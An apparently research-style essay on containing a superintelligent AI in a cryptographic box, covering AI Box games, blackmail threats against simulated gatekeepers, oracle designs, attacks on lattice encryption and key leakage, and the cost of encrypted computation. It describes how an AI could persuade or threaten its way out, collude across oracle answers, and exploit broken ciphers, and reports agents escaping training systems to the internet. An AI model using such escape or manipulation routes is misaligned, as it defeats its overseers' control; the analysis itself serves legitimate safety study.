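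A forum user called Tuxedage had similar results in 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports a win as the AI against a player called SoundLogic and another win as the gatekeeper. So many people then asked to play that Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders, and lost to both. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The gatekeeper had paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for letting the AI out. By the end of the year, Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses.

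There were too few games to estimate how often people give in. Yudkowsky's three wins in five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers. They were volunteers who had sought him out, and the stakes changed along the way. A gatekeeper with $10 to lose also has little reason to refuse, while a real guard would believe that a great deal depended on refusing. But a human played the AI, so the two losses are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Even one honest win is a problem for someone designing a secure system, because if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out, precautions that the gatekeeper can switch off cannot make the system more than 99% secure.

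The games are most relevant to Trask's version, in which a person reads the predictions and decides what to do next. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides, lists Yudkowsky and Tuxedage as successful players and expects a superintelligence to do at least as well, "if it can have a conversation with a human". Christiano's arbiter removes the conversation. The slides also rate output as safer if the AI controls it less directly or has optimized it for a known goal other than persuasion. Showing a result to the developers is much less risky than publishing it.

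### Threats against simulated people

One reader of Christiano's post thought the owner would regret starting the AI even before it produced any output. A superhuman AI could probably create humanlike minds inside the box. Those minds would die when the owner switched the machine off, and the AI could torture them until the owner released it. Since a careful owner would know this in advance, the reader asked how the quarantine was better than never running the code.

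The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a more elaborate version that targets the gatekeeper's self-interest. The AI says it has created a million perfect copies of the gatekeeper, each in the exact situation the gatekeeper was in five minutes ago, and will torture every copy that refuses to release it. It then asks how sure the gatekeeper is of being outside the box. A gatekeeper who thinks they are equally likely to be any of the million and one people in that situation would put the chance of being the original at about one in a million.

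A threat like this works only if the AI can carry it out and has reason to expect the gatekeeper to give in. To simulate the gatekeeper, the AI would need far more information about them than a text conversation provides. Some people say they would switch off any AI that made such a threat. An AI able to simulate them accurately would predict this, so it would gain nothing by making the threat.

In Christiano's scheme the AI can't deliver a threat, because the owner sees one bit from the arbiter and the AI has already stopped running. The moral worry is harder to remove, because an owner who believes the AI may be creating people in order to hurt them can feel pressured without receiving a message, and encryption prevents anyone without the key from checking. The reply in the thread was that an AI able to exploit people's values without communicating would be dangerous even if its code were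 only stored on a disk. That is a fair answer to the claim that the box makes blackmail easier, but it doesn't address the question of why anyone should run the code.

### Could anyone certify a friendly AI?

Replacing the human reader with an arbiter moves the difficulty into the arbiter's test. Yudkowsky joined the 2010 discussion to say that Christiano's plan would be useful only if three things were true at the same time:

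1. People can prove that a mind is friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it.
2. People can build a hostile superintelligence.
3. People can't yet build a friendly AI directly.

He thought the combination very unlikely. The proof methods he had in mind would start with a fairly simple AI that trusted programmers had built with good intentions, and preserve those intentions while the AI rewrote itself, perhaps a billion times. Proving that a finished mind from a hostile source was safe would take considerably stronger methods than these, and he expected that anyone who had them could build a friendly AI themselves.

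Christiano thought that certifying a friendly AI was probably much easier than finding one, though he allowed that the research of the time might find one first. Other readers argued that checking a proof is usually far easier than discovering it, and that the AI in the box would have to do the discovering. They added that the arbiter could be very strict, since rejecting a good AI would lose the owner some time and money, and only a wrong acceptance would be dangerous. One reader imagined a system of equations whose every solution was the source code of a friendly AI. People might have no hope of solving it, but they could test a proposed solution by plugging it in.

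Someone listed "verification of a proof of friendliness is easier than its production" among the points Yudkowsky presumably accepted, and was told it was false. The person who replied never gave a fuller explanation because it was too long to write. The thread does contain one good reason for doubt, since it notes that the arbiter's mistakes won't be random. Suppose a test wrongly passes only one unsafe program in a billion. That might be good enough for programs written by honest engineers, but a hostile superintelligence would search for the exceptions and submit one, so the test must have none that the AI can find.

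Another reader suggested running several arbiters. If two arbiters share no code or methods, and each has an exploitable flaw with probability 0.5, an AI can fool both with probability 0.25. Someone objected that the owner could never be confident that the flaws were independent. If both arbiters depend on the same mistaken idea of friendliness, for example, the probability stays at 0.5.

Part of the disagreement is about the order of discoveries. People may learn enough about minds to build a dangerous one while still being far from understanding friendliness, as Yudkowsky himself had long argued. In that case, the second and third conditions could easily both hold. The first condition is harder to meet. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky's own approach would yield a checker, which would require the AI to show that its program could be derived from a known friendly program by steps that each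 preserve friendliness. But anyone who has a known friendly program to start from has already built a friendly AI, and needs the box only to get a more capable one.

### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2016) proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Yampolskiy cited this theorem when he called powerful AI uncontainable, and it seems to settle the matter against the arbiter.

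The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program *T* in isolation and harms people only if *T* finishes. To determine whether HaltHarm is harmful, the procedure would have to determine whether *T* finishes.

Suppose *T* checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To decide whether this HaltHarm is dangerous, the procedure would have to decide Goldbach's conjecture, which says no such number exists. With other choices of *T*, it would have to decide every other question that such a search could answer.

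Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm "and allows it otherwise". The theorem depends on that last condition. An arbiter that rejects everything is computable and never passes a harmful program, but no arbiter can reject every harmful program and also accept every harmless one.

An arbiter that demands a proof falls between these extremes. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The arbiter goes through the list once, so it always finishes, and it never has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. If the proof is valid and the axioms are true, the program has the property. If there is no proof, or the AI can't find one, the arbiter rejects the program. It will reject some harmless programs, including versions of HaltHarm whose *T* runs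 forever though nobody can prove it, but the owner can do without them.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered two ways around their result. The first was to accept approximate answers, which they said would leave a small but positive error rate at best. With a proof checker, however, all the errors that the theorem forces can be wrong rejections. The second was formal verification, which establishes facts about restricted classes of programs and is already used in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They argued that it can't help with a superintelligence, because a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty must be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious objection to verifying the AI itself, but the arbiter examines only what the AI hands over, and the owner can require that to be something simple, such as a list of prime factors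 or a short program without loops.

The objection is strong again if the owner wants a whole friendly AI. The AI in the box might then have to prove a statement about how an extremely complicated program will behave in the world, and somebody has to write that statement first. One participant in the 2010 thread, who doubted that provably friendly AI was possible even in principle, wrote, "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." The statement takes one line for factoring, but nobody in the thread could write the equivalent for friendliness.

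### Letting out only a few bits

The owner can avoid much of this by limiting the AI's possible answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered a worst case in which a question-answering AI is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would free it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers that its owner has approved in advance. They thought it highly unlikely that either answer would lead to its release if the only choices were yes and no.

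Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this protection weakens as the answers get longer. There are 2^*k* messages of *k* bits. Let *d*(*m*) be the probability of disaster if people receive message *m*, and let *p* be the probability of disaster if the message is chosen at random. Each message is then equally likely, so *p* is the average of all the *d*(*m*):

*p* = [*d*(*m*₁) + *d*(*m*₂) + … ] / 2^*k*.

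None of the terms is negative, so none can exceed the whole sum, which is 2^*k* × *p*. Even if the AI picks the worst message of all, the probability of disaster is therefore at most 2^*k* × *p*. With *p* at one in a billion:

| Length of message | Number of messages | Highest possible risk from the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
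| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | no guarantee (the formula gives more than 1) |

The bound holds however clever the AI is, so it works well with encryption. The cipher closes off the other channels, and the bound limits what the AI can do with the one that remains. But thirty bits is less than four letters of ordinary computer text. The argument can't rule out that four letters could destroy the world, though it doesn't show that they could. When a reader asked about an output of 65,536 bits, Terrisse pointed out that this was 8,192 characters, which seemed like more than enough to talk someone into opening the box.

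Someone still has to estimate *p*, and nobody can measure a risk of one in a billion by trial and error. The estimate must also describe people who believe the random message came from the AI and act on it, because people who know it is noise will ignore it and make *p* look far too low. The AI's silence also counts as a message. When Christiano's readers discussed an AI that refuses to help, one pointed out that the owner might respond by running a similar AI with more resources, which could be the first AI's goal.

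How much hidden influence the AI can have depends on the number of messages it can choose from, which may be much smaller than their length suggests. When only one answer can get past the arbiter, as with the ordered prime factors, the AI has just two options, even if the answer is a trillion bits long. Ordinary language gives the AI far more options than the task needs. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs a single bit, but a natural reply takes a dozen words and leaves a great deal of room for hidden influence.

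*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a forum post, proposes getting the wording from a weaker model that the owner trusts. The owner mixes the two models' probabilities for each next word and caps the mixture's KL divergence, which measures in bits how far it departs from what the trusted model would have written. The powerful model then uses the allowed divergence to choose the drug rather than to phrase the advice. A commenter noticed that a small divergence is also enough to force very unlikely actions. If the trusted model would do something terrible once in a trillion times, forcing that action takes only about 40 bits, because 2^40 is about a trillion. The commenter suggested instead letting the powerful model choose only among the actions that make up the most likely 98% of the trusted model's behavior.

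Repeated use undermines any limit on a single message. Suppose the owner asks for a hundred answers of 10 bits each. If a different person acts on each answer and none of them knows about the others, the total risk is at most about one in 10,000. But if one person reads all the answers, they amount to a 1,000-bit message, and the bound is useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an owner who trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The owner might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if the owner can verify and reward the first half before starting the second oracle. Otherwise the two can collude, each giving a half that is harmless alone. The AI must also care only about its reward for the current answer, which encryption can't ensure. If it cares about more than that, it could spread a plan over many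 answers.

Their second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, allows long answers by removing the oracle's incentive to manipulate anyone. Before each question, a random event decides whether people will see the answer. If they will, the oracle shuts down without a reward before they read it. If they won't, an automatic system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it answers as if nobody will.

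Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company headed for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. As intended, the network learned to ignore its own influence, so its errors fell to zero for unpublished predictions but not for published ones. The experiment didn't involve an AI that was trying to escape. The design works only if an automatic system can score the answer and the AI's only goal is the reward its owner has specified.

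Counting bits also fails when the output is a program that someone will run. Christiano's arbiter reveals a single bit, but if that bit is 1, the owner runs the AI that Hal wrote and decrypts its output. Hal can choose any program that passes the test, and if the program is 10,000 characters long, that choice can carry up to 80,000 bits. The owner's safety then depends entirely on what the arbiter has proved about the program.

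## Would the encryption hold against a superhuman attacker?

In the 2010 discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a defender of the scheme said its weak point was the friendliness test. They argued that a quarantine with a security proof would work "unless my computational assumptions are incorrect". Another reader asked whether "we were wrong about lattices" would be any consolation once a hostile AI had taken over the world.

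Even if the mathematics held, a mistake in the software could let an attacker bypass the encryption, or the hardware could leak the key.

### Equations with small errors

Most current FHE schemes rely on a problem called *learning with errors* (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The secret is a list of numbers, and the attacker gets equations about them that are all slightly wrong.

Suppose the secret numbers are *a* = 4 and *b* = 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 31. Then 3*a* + 5*b* is 47, which is 16 modulo 31, and 2*a* + 9*b* is 71, which is 9 modulo 31. Anyone who has these two equations can find *a* and *b* with school algebra. But if the right-hand sides are each off by one, at 17 and 8, the same algebra gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 14, which is double the true value of *b*. With two unknowns, an attacker could still test all 961 possible pairs against a few more equations. Real schemes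 have hundreds of unknowns or more, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

To encrypt a bit, the owner takes a new equation, such as 6*a* + 2*b* = 7, and adds a small error to get 8. To encrypt a 0, the owner publishes 8. To encrypt a 1, the owner also adds 15, about half of 31, and publishes 23. Someone who knows the secret can work out the true value, 7, and subtract it. A result of 1, which is close to zero, means the bit is 0, and a result of 16 means it is 1. The numbers 8 and 23 look equally random to everyone else.

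LWE is a lattice problem because the error-free right-hand sides for all possible secrets form a regular grid of points. The published numbers lie close to one of those points, and finding the nearest grid point reveals the secret.

Storing so many equations takes a lot of memory. A common variant, *Ring-LWE*, generates a block of equations from one list of coefficients by rotating the list and flipping some signs. For 1,024 unknowns, it stores 1,024 coefficients instead of about a million. *Module-LWE* uses several such blocks together. Most practical FHE schemes use these structured versions because they are much faster, but the regularity might help an attacker.

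### Why a proof of security is out of reach

A guess at an LWE secret is easy to check by putting the numbers into the equations and seeing whether all the errors are small. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes, an attacker could find the secret quickly, and could break every other FHE scheme for the same reason. A proof that FHE is secure would therefore also prove that P and NP are different, which nobody had done by early December 2026.

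Even a proof that P and NP are different would not be enough, because it would show only that some problems with easily checked solutions have hard cases. Encryption needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Regev partly closed this gap for learning with errors (LWE) by proving that anyone who could solve random instances could use a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems in their hardest cases. The hardness of those lattice problems is still an assumption. One of Christiano's readers estimated a 75% chance that provably secure homomorphic encryption exists if P and NP are different.

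Bootstrapping usually also requires assuming that the encryption stays secure when the host holds the secret key encrypted under itself. The standard definition of security doesn't cover messages that depend on the key. An owner who knows in advance how long Hal will run can avoid the assumption by preparing a chain of keys and encrypting each under the next, but a long computation needs a very long chain.

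### AI and code-breaking in late 2026

The case for trusting learning with errors (LWE) is that attempts to solve it have failed, and AI has changed how strong that evidence is.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and said the public was in no immediate danger. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the main ones use structured lattices.

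US agencies described the danger in different ways. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on December 2 three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

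The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. Their statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who helped devise one of the multi-party protocols of the 1980s. She had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

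On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the lattice problems behind FHE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, had seen the papers two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the algorithm's running time as *quasi-polynomial*. For a fixed number of blocks, it grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the block size.

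This growth is far slower than cryptographers had expected. If an attack takes 2^100 steps and the number of steps grows exponentially with *n*, doubling *n* squares that number to 2^200. If the number of steps is instead *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, an attack also takes 2^100 steps at *n* = 1,024, but doubling *n* raises this only to 2^121. The actual algorithm needs vastly more steps to begin with. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of NIST's standards, and called the scale "galactic".

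Ryan (2026) pointed out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that those standards use blocks of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the algorithm has an advantage only at extremely large sizes. NIST's two main lattice standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, which limits what the attack gains. FHE schemes often use a single block, with *n* in the thousands or tens of thousands, and their designers increase *n* when they need more security or longer computations, which is the kind of growth that helps the attack most. But CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs covers only the two standards, and FHE differs from them in other ways that strongly affect an attack, such as modulus size. The result therefore weakens the theoretical case for structured FHE without providing a practical way to break it.

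A second result needs no quantum computer. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain search problems require a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size, and published a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that refuting the hypothesis would not show that P equals NP. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) assumed a theorem from OpenAI's work and derived from it a slightly faster attack on structured LWE with binary secrets, where every secret number is 0 or 1. Some FHE schemes use such secrets to reduce noise. The note, which ChatGPT wrote "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, disclaims any practical attack. Szeider calculated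 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the underlying algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen published what he believed was a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* noted that FHE would be among the schemes it broke. Eight days after Chen published, two readers independently found an error that he couldn't repair.

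FHE can also use plain LWE, which would be a safer choice for a box than the usual structured schemes. Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thought that other results in the papers strengthened the case for using them. Anthropic said that the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Unstructured schemes are slower, but Christiano was willing to accept "great expense" for his quarantine. The box would still depend on the difficulty of a problem that AI systems have only recently begun to study, and Hal would be more capable than those systems.

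### Mistakes in the software

A program can be insecure even if the mathematical problem it relies on is hard to solve. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for flaws in published cryptographic designs and then checked what they found. Eight designs failed, several of them based on lattices. One was a commitment scheme, which should have bound its user to a single message but could be opened to any message. Another was a voting protocol that failed to let voters hide their choices from someone coercing them. In every case the flaw was in what the designers had built on the hard problem, which remained unsolved.

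FHE libraries have had similar trouble. Zellic's *The security and pitfalls of fully homomorphic encryption* describes two papers in which attackers slightly more powerful than the standard security definition allows could recover secret keys from several established libraries, including SEAL and OpenFHE. Under that definition, which Christiano's reduction also uses, the attacker never sees a decrypted result, but the attackers in these papers could see some. In Christiano's design, the owner decrypts the arbiter's verdict and, if it is favorable, the new AI's output. If outsiders can learn those results, the box needs an encryption scheme that stays secure when attackers see decrypted results.

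The defense in the 2010 thread was that encryption alone is much easier to build correctly than a whole secure system, and that cryptographic containment would need little else. That still seems right compared with an ordinary sandbox. In spring 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training systems got onto the internet through unknown flaws in the one piece of network software they could use. An encrypted Hal couldn't have attacked that software in the same way, because its instructions never run unencrypted on the host. But the programs that create the key, encrypt Hal and decrypt the verdict all handle unencrypted secrets, so a single error in them could undo the protection.

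### The machine that holds the key

Computers leak information about what they are doing through their power use, timing and radiation. The host doesn't need to hide these signals because everything it handles is encrypted, but the machine with the key does. Christiano worried that a powerful enough AI might reconstruct the key from very detailed sensor data.

His procedure reduces the danger because the owner creates the key on the other machine before Hal runs and doesn't use it again until Hal is gone. Hal could still learn about the key from the data it receives. If the owner gives it recordings from sensors near the machine that made the key, the encrypted data depends on the key, and the standard definition of security doesn't cover that case. The owner can prevent this by making the key somewhere that none of Hal's data describes. In Trask's version, however, the key holder decrypts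 predictions while the network is still running, and each use of the key is another chance for it to leak.

Christiano suggested handling the key on a quantum computer, which could "probably guarantee that no data was leaked". He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that a quantum computation goes wrong when information about its state escapes into the surroundings, so a correct result is evidence that little escaped. The guarantee wouldn't cover the ordinary electronics that deliver the key and read out the answer, which could still leak.

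Christiano also suggested shredding the key. This is simple if nobody wants any output, as in Terrisse's case. But an owner who wants an answer needs a way to decrypt the approved message and nothing else, and Christiano wrote only that this would take a new cryptographic tool.

One candidate is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but can't see how it works. The owner would put the key inside a program that runs the arbiter's check and decrypts only what passes, obfuscate the program, and destroy every other copy of the key. Christiano's readers knew that perfect obfuscation is impossible. *Obfuscation* (2026) explains that researchers have instead pursued a weaker guarantee, which is that if two programs always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Researchers spent about twenty years on mostly failed attempts before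 making progress on this, and the weaker guarantee doesn't automatically hide a key. Obfuscation also doesn't prevent copying, so anyone with a copy of the program could keep submitting messages until one passed.

Shredding the key protects only against theft and leaks. The public key still contains enough information to determine the secret key, and only the hardness of the lattice problem keeps anyone from working it out. If someone keeps a copy of the encrypted Hal and solves the problem ten years later, they can decrypt Hal without the destroyed key. The owner therefore has to destroy every copy of the ciphertext as well.

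### The flaw in Terrisse's first scheme

In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, Terrisse wrote that FHE schemes with perfect secrecy existed, slowed programs by at most a factor of three, and needed a quantum computer. He concluded that people could run "infinitely dangerous programs" without learning anything about them.

Terrisse was relying on a scheme by Min Liang. On closer examination, he found that whoever ran the encrypted program could extract information about its code, so the secrecy was not perfect. The published scheme had a mistake in its proof, a type of failure Christiano had listed as possible for his own box.

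On ordinary computers, a single host can't offer perfect secrecy for every computation and still return short answers. Suppose the host has a table of a million bits, and the owner sends an encrypted number that says which bit to look up. With perfect secrecy, the encrypted number could stand for any position in the table, each under a different key. The host's reply must then decrypt to the first bit under one key, to the second bit under another, and so on. The reply therefore has to contain the whole table, which the owner could have requested without encryption. This argument doesn't apply to computational security, because an attacker with limited time can't try all the keys, or to multi-party computation (MPC), because it uses several hosts.

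### What the AI could do with a broken cipher

Hal is part of the encrypted message, unlike an ordinary code-breaker, who starts with a ciphertext and tries to recover the message. Hal computes with its own unencrypted bits and never sees the ciphertexts in the host's memory, the random numbers used to make them, or the secret key. Even if Hal discovered a fast way to solve LWE, it would have nothing to use the method on unless something leaked in.

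Christiano's reduction shows that Hal can have no noticeable effect if the encryption is secure, but not that Hal can act freely if the encryption is broken. Hal could exploit a broken cipher only if its thoughts caused some physical difference outside, such as a change in the host's power use. A ciphertext that a long calculation could break may still have no visible pattern that would affect the power supply. An attack that takes a supercomputer a month helps Hal only if somebody outside runs it.

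For that reason, the advances of 2026 matter most when the attacker is outside the box. A rival company or a government could copy the encrypted Hal, use its own AI to break the encryption, and run Hal without any protection. A quantum attack is also more useful to them than to Hal, which runs on an ordinary computer. But whether the attacker is an outsider or Hal, the owner loses the proof that Hal can't influence its host and must rely instead on engineers' judgment about a machine running a program cleverer than they are.

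MPC's security proof holds even if lattice problems turn out to be easy, as long as the participants stay separate and honest. The three computers in Terrisse's design also need private connections. If those connections use the public-key encryption that protects the internet, security again depends on a hardness assumption, perhaps one that the American laboratories have just weakened. The participants could instead use *one-time pads*, which are lists of random bits that both ends share in advance and use only once. Pads give perfect secrecy but have to be as long as all the messages they protect, and the computers exchange messages for every multiplication. Dedicated wires would make the pads unnecessary if nobody could tap them.

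The original protocols guarantee a correct result only if fewer than a third of the participating computers cheat, so the owner needs at least four computers to withstand one that cheats.

CIRG encouraged everyone adopting the NIST standards to use hybrids, which combine schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations. A box could use a hybrid too. The owner would encrypt Hal with FHE, split the ciphertext into shares, and have several computers do the homomorphic arithmetic on those shares. To read Hal, an attacker would have to collect enough shares and break the lattice encryption. But every operation in the FHE computation would have to run under MPC, so the computation would have the overhead of both.

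## What encrypted computation costs

Christiano expected his quarantine to need far more computing resources than ordinary computing does, and later writers gave figures ranging from 24 times as much to a million times as much. The figures differ so widely because they are for different methods, programs and years.

### Where the overhead comes from

Encrypted numbers take up far more space than ordinary ones. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs AI models under FHE on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run most AI. Like most current systems of this kind, it uses CKKS, an encryption scheme that packs many approximate decimal numbers into one ciphertext. A full ciphertext in Cerium consists of two lists of 65,536 numbers, each up to 1,446 bits long, or about 24 megabytes. It holds 32,768 values, so a value that normally takes 2 bytes takes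 about 720.

Even unencrypted weights take up more space, because the host has to convert them into a special format before it can multiply ciphertexts by them. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, normally needs about 16 gigabytes. Conversion raises this to 112 terabytes, though Cerium's compression cuts that to less than a hundredth.

Packing saves work because adding two ciphertexts adds all 32,768 pairs of values at once. But a neural network also has to combine values from different positions in the same list, and the host must first rotate the list to line them up. Rotations are among the slowest operations in FHE. In *Felid*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the rotations in one step of a small language model from 102,480 to 480 by packing the data differently.

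Multiplication also adds noise, so the host has to keep bootstrapping. For Llama 3 8B to read a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), Cerium performs 5,890 bootstraps. One bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia B200 GPU, so together they would account for about 85 of the 241 seconds the whole job takes. Functions that aren't made of additions and multiplications increase the number of bootstraps. The host has to replace them with polynomials, as Trask did with the sigmoid, and a more accurate polynomial needs more multiplications.

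Encrypted programs can't skip unnecessary work. An ordinary program runs only the branch it needs, but the host of an encrypted program can't read the bit *b* that decides between two branches. It therefore computes the results of both, *x* and *y*, and then *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, which equals *x* if *b* is 1 and *y* if *b* is 0. Loops must also run for their maximum length, so a search that usually finishes in 10 steps but might need a million has to run for a million every time. An owner who wants to contain an AI can't avoid this extra work, because a program that could finish early could also send signals through its running time.

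This affects neural networks less than it affects most programs because they perform the same operations on every input, as Magri, Marsh and Gebheim (2026) point out in *Meeting in the Middle*. But some large models send each token through only a few of their specialized subnetworks. If a model uses 8 out of 256 for each token, its encrypted version has to compute all 256, which is 32 times the work in those layers. An encrypted model also can't stop when its answer is complete, so it has to keep producing tokens up to a fixed limit.

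MPC needs no bootstrapping, and it avoids FHE's huge ciphertexts because a share is about as large as the number it hides. Its main overhead is the messages that the shareholders must exchange to multiply numbers. They can handle a whole layer of independent multiplications in one *round* of messages, so the waiting time depends on the number of successive layers. *EncFormer* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models, where the overhead comes from long chains of computation in FHE-only systems and from repeated interaction in MPC-only systems.

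### Estimates of the overhead since 2018

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) put the overhead of each multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for MPC. Encrypted numbers also took over 1,000 times as much storage, and MPC sent more than 16 bytes of messages to multiply two 16-bit numbers. They concluded that neither method could be used to train large neural networks, and proposed splitting a model's layers among several parties instead. Trask, who had published his encrypted network the year before, was a co-author.

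A later post on the forum LessWrong makes the fullest case against cryptographic boxing on grounds of computational overhead. According to the post, FHE has an overhead of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and having several parties run the computation jointly under MPC adds another factor of 100 or more. The post concludes that boxing is infeasible, even if hardware improves a great deal.

To see what such figures mean, suppose that a training run normally costs $100 million and that the finished model answers a question in one second. If cost and time both rise in proportion to the overhead, the results are:

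| Overhead | Cost of the training run | Time for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 times | $2.4 billion | 24 seconds |
| 1,000 times | $100 billion | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 times | $1 trillion | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | $100 trillion | 11.6 days |

The largest sum is close to the world's annual economic output. But people would wait 17 minutes, or even 11.6 days, for the answer to an important question. Cost is therefore a much stronger argument against training an AI under encryption than against using one that way.

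The post assumes the owner encrypts everything, including training. Christiano's scheme encrypts a finished program, which is enough only if the AI can't do harm during training. That isn't a safe assumption for current methods, because in 2026 OpenAI agents got onto the internet from the company's training systems.

### Two errors in the case against FHE

The post estimates that the computation FHE requires is proportional to λ⁴ × 2^*L*, where λ is the security level, usually 128, and *L* is the depth of the computation, the number of operations that must run in sequence. By this formula, each additional step doubles the computation required, and no computer could run a deep neural network under FHE.

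In some schemes without bootstrapping, the cost grows exponentially. In the toy scheme with the key 101, each multiplication roughly squares the noise, which doubles its number of digits, so each further multiplication requires a key twice as long. Bootstrapping keeps the ciphertexts within a fixed size, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

Measurements confirm this. Llama 3 8B passes its data through 32 similar blocks in sequence. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed one block of Cerium's version at about 10.6 seconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU. At that rate, 32 blocks would take about 340 seconds, close to the 370 seconds Jayashankar and colleagues measured for the whole model. If the formula were right, the whole model would take at least two billion times as long as one block, even if each block added only one step to the depth.

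The post also gives a figure of about 9 seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers, which is plausible for a scheme that works on one bit at a time. Long multiplication takes about 1,000 AND gates, plus another 5,000 gates to add up the results. An ordinary processor needs a millisecond or more for each encrypted gate, so the total is at least 6 seconds.

Current AI systems don't multiply this way. Cerium multiplies two encrypted 128-by-128 matrices in 40.8 milliseconds. The standard method for multiplying matrices this size takes about 2.1 million multiplications, so each one takes about 20 nanoseconds on average, which is hundreds of millions of times faster than 9 seconds. The comparison favors Cerium because its numbers are approximate and it runs on a GPU. It also needs many multiplications to do at once.

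A general-purpose program such as Hal might not fit this pattern. *SoK* (Xue, Xin and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten approaches to FHE and identifies only three as promising for AI applications that mix matrix arithmetic with other operations, such as sorting. The post's range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is reasonable despite its mistaken formula, but the upper end applies to programs that run bit by bit on ordinary processors.

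### Encrypted language models in 2025 and 2026

The best recent measurements for neural networks fall in the lower half of that range. Jayashankar and colleagues timed the same models with and without encryption, which makes the overhead easy to calculate:

| Model and task | GPU | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, classifying a small image | B200 | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | about 230 times |
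| BERT-Base, reading 128 tokens | B200 | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | about 5,700 times |
| Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | B200 | 241 s | 0.02 s | about 12,000 times |
| Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | H100 | 370 s | 0.03 s | about 12,000 times |

ResNet-20 and BERT-Base are older and much smaller than Llama. Small models leave most of a GPU idle when they run unencrypted, which partly explains why their overhead looks lower.

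These times are falling quickly. An earlier system, Nexus, would have taken an estimated 13,271 seconds to do the Llama task on four A100 GPUs, while Cerium took 155 seconds on four GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in September 2026, that took 366 seconds on one H100. Two months later, TurboFHE took 94.5 seconds on the same kind of GPU, about 3,000 times as long as Cerium's unencrypted run. Speed does not increase in proportion to the number of GPUs. TurboFHE took 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, about four times as fast as on one.

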